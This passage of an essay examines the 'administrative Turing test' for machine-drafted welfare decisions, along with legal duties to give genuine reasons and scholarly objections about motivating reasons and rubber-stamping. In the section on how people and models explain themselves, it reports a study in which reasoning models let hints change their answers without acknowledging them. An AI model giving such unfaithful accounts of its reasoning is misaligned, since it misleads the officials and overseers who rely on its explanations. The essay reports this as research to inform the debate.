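3. The blind comparisons begin. Once evaluators choose the machine draft in at least 50 per cent of cases, the authority can start to issue the machine decisions they select.
4. Some machine decisions go out without a final human check. All three tracks continue, and the software receives more cases the better it does in the comparisons.

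The last phase no longer has a person sign every decision, which was a safeguard in the earlier versions. Slosser and colleagues acknowledge the risk and would automate only some decisions.

The 50 per cent threshold is a placeholder until somebody has tested what the limit should be, but under any threshold of this kind, a slightly worse draft counts the same as an unlawful one. Suppose the evaluators choose the machine draft in 500 of 1,000 pairs. In another 450, the human draft is slightly better, and in the last 50 the machine has misapplied the statute. The software still meets the threshold. If the authority then issues 4,000 similar decisions unchecked, about 200 of them will be unlawful. A limit on serious errors would protect citizens better than a limit on lost comparisons. But someone would have to decide what counts as an error, and Slosser and colleagues say that there is no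 objective standard for checking decisions systematically.

### Doubts of their own

Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt had already raised several doubts about the proposal in their 2022 post. They were less sure that explanations could work the same way beyond routine decisions, to which the chapter confines its argument. Parent A's application may be one of these harder cases, since "serious" is an open term.

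They were also concerned about trust, since people may accept a standard explanation from a human they believe to be unbiased but reject the same words from a machine. Author blindness does not address this reaction, because it concerns what the official knows. Keeping the recipient uninformed too, as the working paper envisages, might avoid the reaction but would conflict with rules such as the French duty to disclose the use of an algorithm.

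Their final doubt is that, if today's human explanations are too thin, using them as the benchmark may strengthen authorities' reluctance to say more. The post itself describes a typical refusal as boilerplate that states the rules and says vaguely that the applicant did not meet the criteria. Such a letter would probably not meet the Danish requirement to link the reasons to the facts of the case.

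The training data make this problem worse. The working paper assumes that past decisions are generally correct and well reasoned, which is doubtful for lost-earnings cases. A model trained on badly reasoned letters would reproduce their faults, and officials who are used to such letters might find its drafts convincing.

### What has been tried

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the administrative Turing test. In the closest experiment, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. Officials there send questions to claimants and employers to establish the facts before deciding a claim, and the researchers' software drafted such questions. Eight adjudicators prepared questionnaires for old cases, with the software in some weeks and without it in others. Six reviewers, who did not know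 the questionnaires' origin, then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs, each time indicating which would be better to send.

In 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the software's unedited questionnaires 54 per cent of the time and the ones the agency had originally sent 31 per cent of the time. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1). On average, adjudicators who used the software did not produce measurably better questionnaires or work measurably faster. They showed little sign of rubber-stamping, since they sent the software's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the unedited ones.

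Even without the software, the adjudicators in the trial did better than the agency had done originally. Reviewers preferred their questionnaires in 56 per cent of comparisons and the original ones in 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Olsen and colleagues hope for this extra care from the human track. But the blind comparison would then measure the software against caseworkers at their best, and the software might do worse than they do while still improving on the letters that families normally receive.

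The Copenhagen researchers have had links to real casework from the start. The working paper refers to the EcoKnow project for its lost-earnings scenario, which it says exists in both human-only and ADM systems. Olsen now leads LEXplain, a 2025–2028 project funded by the Research Council of Norway. According to the University of Bergen's *LEXplain* page, lawyers and computer scientists from Bergen and Copenhagen are working with tax and social authorities in Norway and Denmark to adapt AI to the duty to give reasons.

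The University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)* page divides the project into the history of legal explanation, the use of hybrid AI to support it, and the introduction of such systems under the AI Act. Neither university mentions plans for a blind comparison of drafts.

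## The objection that reasons must be the real ones

The human standard allows an authority to give good legal reasons for a decision without knowing why the software drafted it as it did. Critics object that the stated reasons must also be the ones the authority acted on.

The fullest version of this objection appears in Sarid and Ben-Zvi's *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, published in the *Modern Law Review* in 2023. They criticize the universal inscrutability argument, which holds that human minds are as opaque as algorithms, so algorithmic opacity raises no special objection. They attribute this argument to Yavar Bathaee, Bernard Bell and Aziz Huq, and never cite Olsen. Legal scholars have cited "What's in the Box?", a 2021 chapter, for its distinction between causal and legal explanation, but much of the later discussion comes from Olsen and his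 co-authors. The dispute became direct only in 2025, when Slosser and Olsen defended the universal inscrutability argument and cited their own chapter for it.

### Motivating reasons

Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept, for the sake of argument, that nobody has adequate access to the brain processes behind a decision. Like Olsen and colleagues, they think these processes may explain a decision but cannot justify it. They disagree with Olsen and colleagues about what the law requires instead, and say it requires motivating reasons.

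A motivating reason is a consideration that the decision-maker thought favoured the decision and acted on. A normative reason really does favour the decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. In their example, a lactose-intolerant person refuses a piece of cake in the mistaken belief that it contains milk. The person has a motivating reason to refuse, but no normative one. Conversely, in Parent A's case, the child's normal school attendance might be a normative reason for refusing compensation even if nobody at the municipality thought of it until the appeal.

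Their main legal example is *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce had said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting-rights law. The Court found this reason contrived and sent the decision back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", so a respectable reason was not enough if the Secretary had not acted on it.

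Sarid and Ben-Zvi add that people can usually tell others what motivated them, and others can then criticise the answer. They admit that officials sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but a mistake about someone's reasons does not make that person inscrutable. American courts can look beyond an agency's official record if there is strong evidence of bad faith. An algorithm never acts in bad faith, and an inscrutable one has no motivating reasons to disclose.

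The problem remains when a human signs the decision, because an official who relies on a prediction must justify relying on something she does not understand. She could point to the model's accuracy, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi call a second-order reason (a reason for acting on other reasons). Suppose the municipality wrote to Parent A that its model had been right in 95 per cent of past cases and had recommended refusal. Even if the letter were truthful, it would not explain why the illness is not serious or meet the Danish requirements.

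Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that when authorities rely on such algorithms, the state uses force against people without treating them as able to understand why. They think accuracy and speed will outweigh this drawback in many cases, so they do not conclude that authorities should give up the algorithms. They also fear that many such decisions together could make public life feel mysterious again, reversing what the sociologist Max Weber called disenchantment. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, is less willing to treat accuracy as decisive.

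Their definition of an inscrutable algorithm covers only predictions that nobody can verify independently on receiving them, such as a forecast that a person will commit another offence. It leaves out facial recognition, because a person can compare the two faces. An official can likewise read the hospital's letters and judge whether a child's illness has grave consequences, so the network in Parent A's case may fall outside the definition, even if its weights are hard to interpret. The objection then applies to Parent A only if the official does not make that judgement.

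### The reply from Copenhagen

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that the law requires justification but deny that a justification needs a motive behind it. An AI system may have no motives and still produce reasons that justify a decision. If those reasons are as good as a human official's, it does not matter that they were nobody's motives. Even a person's actual motive may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision.

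Olsen and his co-authors add that administrative law requires an explanation of the decision, not of the person who made it. If any motivation matters, it is the institution's. An official who has to elaborate on a refusal, for example, reconstructs the municipality's reasons and leaves out personal ones.

Slosser and Olsen partly misread Sarid and Ben-Zvi in this reply. They list them among those who say that black-box AI should not be used for legal decisions, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi expressly decline to say. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also use the census case to show that complex bodies, not just individuals, can have motivating reasons. Both sides therefore accept that the relevant reasons belong to the institution, but they disagree about whether the institution must have acted on those reasons.

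Shifting the focus from the official to the institution may even weaken the Copenhagen position. If a caseworker privately resents well-off parents, the municipality can say that this was never its own reason, but it would struggle to say the same of software that it bought, trained on its own decisions and applied to every family. If that software penalises high incomes, income looks very much like a consideration the municipality acted on.

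Slosser and Olsen's reply also contains a tension. They write that the quality of the justifying reasons matters, "and only that", yet they also want institutions robust enough to guard against "persuasive, yet false explanations". They go on to complain that people retrofit explanations to their own decisions whether or not these match "causal reality". That complaint is about false accounts of what drove a decision, although "false explanations" could also mean ones that get the facts or the law wrong, which a reader can check against the file.

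### How well people and models explain themselves

Slosser and Olsen treat retrofitting as a reason why black-box AI may be preferable to black-box humans. Their op-ed reports no experiment, but psychologists have found evidence that humans retrofit their reasons. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

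Participants noticed the swap at once in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Including swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only on the face they had rejected. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

The experiment shows that a sincere, fluent reason can be false, but it does not measure how often officials give false reasons. Choosing quickly between strangers' faces is very different from writing a reasoned refusal based on a medical file, and an official who takes notes while reading can rely on more than memory.

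Language models have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

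In Parent A's case, household income could act like the hint, changing the outcome without appearing in the reasons. The tendency to retrofit reasons is therefore a poor argument for preferring machines, at least if authorities rely on the explanations that machines generate for their own decisions.

The researchers could still find the hint's influence by removing the hint and asking again, much as a technician could test whether income affected a decision. Such a test shows that an input mattered, but not the full process that produced the answer. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that prevailing methods of explainable AI often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, and they therefore challenge explainability as a legal requirement. If they are right, a law requiring the machine's real reasons could produce more explanations that are plausible but inaccurate.

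### "Led to" and "support"

Olsen and colleagues described truthful reasons in the working paper as grounds that "led to" the decision, and in the chapter as grounds that "support" it. They also wrote in the working paper that explanations should be truthful and reflect the most important elements "that have led to the decision". In the chapter, they changed this to elements "relevant to the decision" and left out the word "truthful" in that sentence.

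Nobody has explained the change, and it may be less deliberate than it looks. A footnote in the working paper already defined an explanation as reasons that support the decision, and the chapter still describes German reasons as those that "gave rise to" a decision. But the newer wording suits the human standard better, because a lawful reason that somebody thinks of afterwards can support a refusal but cannot have led to it.

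The official text of section 24 is closer to the 2019 version. Where the authority has discretion, it must state the main considerations that have been decisive (*har været bestemmende*) for how it used that discretion. The facts it must report are those that were given considerable weight (*er tillagt væsentlig betydning*). Both phrases refer to what happened when the authority decided the case, so an argument that would have justified the outcome but that nobody considered satisfies neither.

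German law is plainer still, because section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the essential reasons that moved (*bewogen*) the authority to its decision. This is almost a definition of a motivating reason, although Slosser and Olsen would point out that the reasons must have moved the authority, not a particular official. The EU formula of considerations "which determined the decision" also suggests motivating reasons. The French code is less strict, because it refers to considerations that form the basis (*fondement*) of the decision.

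On their ordinary meaning, the Danish, German and EU rules all require a connection between the stated reasons and the actual decision, and "support" is too weak a word for that connection. None of these texts requires an authority to trace every cause of a decision, however. A caseworker's upbringing, for example, may have influenced a refusal without being a consideration that anyone weighed.

The working paper itself sets such a condition. Olsen and colleagues write that it would be hard to blame an algorithm more than a person for hiding the real reasons, as long as the algorithm's inferences "are included in the explanation". If income affected the classification, that condition would require the municipality to tell Parent A.

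### A lawful reason for an unlawful refusal

The working paper's example of an algorithm that picks up on punctuation can be extended into a hard case. Suppose a caseworker who mostly handled weak applications used many semicolons, and the model learned to treat semicolons as a sign of refusal. It drafts a refusal for Parent A because the notes contain several semicolons. A language model then writes that the child attends school normally and needs treatment only once a month. Both statements are true, and the letter cites the right provision.

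The letter gives the official's real reasons if, after receiving the draft, she reads the medical file, concludes for herself that the consequences are not grave, and would have refused without the draft. The semicolons then explain why she received a draft refusal, but not why the municipality refused. The comparison with a translator who reworks a machine draft fits this case well.

If she signs because the draft looks plausible, the letter is false in the sense that matters under section 24. Nobody at the municipality gave weight to the child's school attendance. Only the software weighed any factors, and it gave weight to punctuation. If the letter had disclosed this, Parent A would have won the appeal at once. The well-written letter therefore defeats the purpose of the duty by concealing the defect that Parent A needed to attack.

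A borderline case is harder for both sides. The official reads the file, finds the evidence evenly balanced, and lets the draft tip her towards refusal. She sincerely believes that the illness is not serious and acts on that belief, so she has a motivating reason. But she would have approved the application if the draft had proposed approval. Her decision seems to satisfy Sarid and Ben-Zvi's requirement, even though the semicolons decided the outcome. The EU formula might catch this case if courts read "determined" strictly, but the official could not disclose in her letter an influence she did not know about.

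Jennifer Cobbe foresaw the second of these situations. In a passage quoted in footnote 58 of the chapter, she warns that public bodies may try to get opaque decisions past the courts "by providing retrospective justifications", and urges courts to scrutinise them. Olsen and colleagues answer that decisions made jointly by people and software are likely to be "more authentic" than those made by either alone, because the software brings in more of the authority's existing practice.

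Consistency with past decisions makes a refusal less arbitrary, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a refusal can match a hundred earlier ones even if somebody invented the stated reason afterwards. Their blind comparison is a better answer. An official who has to choose between a refusal and an approval for the same child cannot simply accept a draft, so the reasons for her choice are more likely to be her own.

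Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider a similar case in American disability benefits. They imagine software that scores applications by how closely their wording resembles that of successful claims, and a chatbot that then writes the justification. They argue that this text may be attached to a decision made on entirely different grounds. They would still allow scores to speed up approvals for people in urgent need, but never to refuse benefits to anyone with a plausible claim. Danish law makes a similar distinction, since an authority that grants an application in full does not have to give reasons and so has no need to give false ones.

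Pasquale and Malgieri also criticise a proposal by the American law professor Eugene Volokh that resembles the administrative Turing test. Volokh would accept machine-written judicial opinions if they matched those of human judges. Pasquale and Malgieri doubt that a pass would stay valid for long as the law develops. The administrative Turing test addresses this by repeating the comparison continuously. They also worry, about both proposals, that judges sometimes discover while writing an opinion that their first impression was wrong, and that a ready-made draft may prevent this. "What's in the Box?" counts this kind of self-checking among the purposes of the duty to give reasons.

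### Officials who must think for themselves

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, turns this worry into a legal demand in the post *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), which does not mention Olsen. He argues that in many cases a responsible human being must work out the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments, and that signing a good text is not enough. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as those on sport fishing licences.

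The main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in unemployment-benefit appeals. The software would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would sign the recommendation or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Five minutes gives a referee little time to think. An hour of testimony at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who had conducted the hearing would already know much of it, but one who had not could check little beyond whether the draft made sense. As experts quoted in press coverage of the plan warned, mistakes would also be hard to undo, because a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

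Pasquale bases the duty to think on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he had relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the representations contained, but he could not adopt the staff's assessment of their worth.

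Pasquale also dismisses generative AI as merely predicting the next word, which is weak support for the argument because it reveals little about how good a model's reasons are. The ruling in *Tickner* does not depend on that claim. The minister's staff were capable of legal reasoning, but their summary still could not replace the minister's own consideration. The case interprets one Australian statute and does not bind a Danish municipality, but it makes the distinction that decided the hard case a legal requirement. The Copenhagen procedures could meet such a duty if the official had the file and enough time to consider it, but providing both would reduce the savings that make automation attractive.

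It is hard to prove afterwards whether an official thought about a case. Pasquale mentions "thoughtfulness audits", an idea from the law professor Adam Samaha, along with Samaha's doubts about their cost and about how to define a rubber stamp. A municipality could run a fairly cheap audit on closed cases by taking 200 borderline applications and randomly attaching a well-written draft refusal to 100 of them and an equally well-written draft approval to the rest. If officials refused 90 of the first hundred and 15 of the second, the draft would have decided the outcome in roughly 75 per cent of cases, give or take 9 percentage points. If they refused about 50 in each group, the drafts would have had little overall effect on the outcomes, and the municipality would have better grounds for presenting the reasons in its letters as its own.
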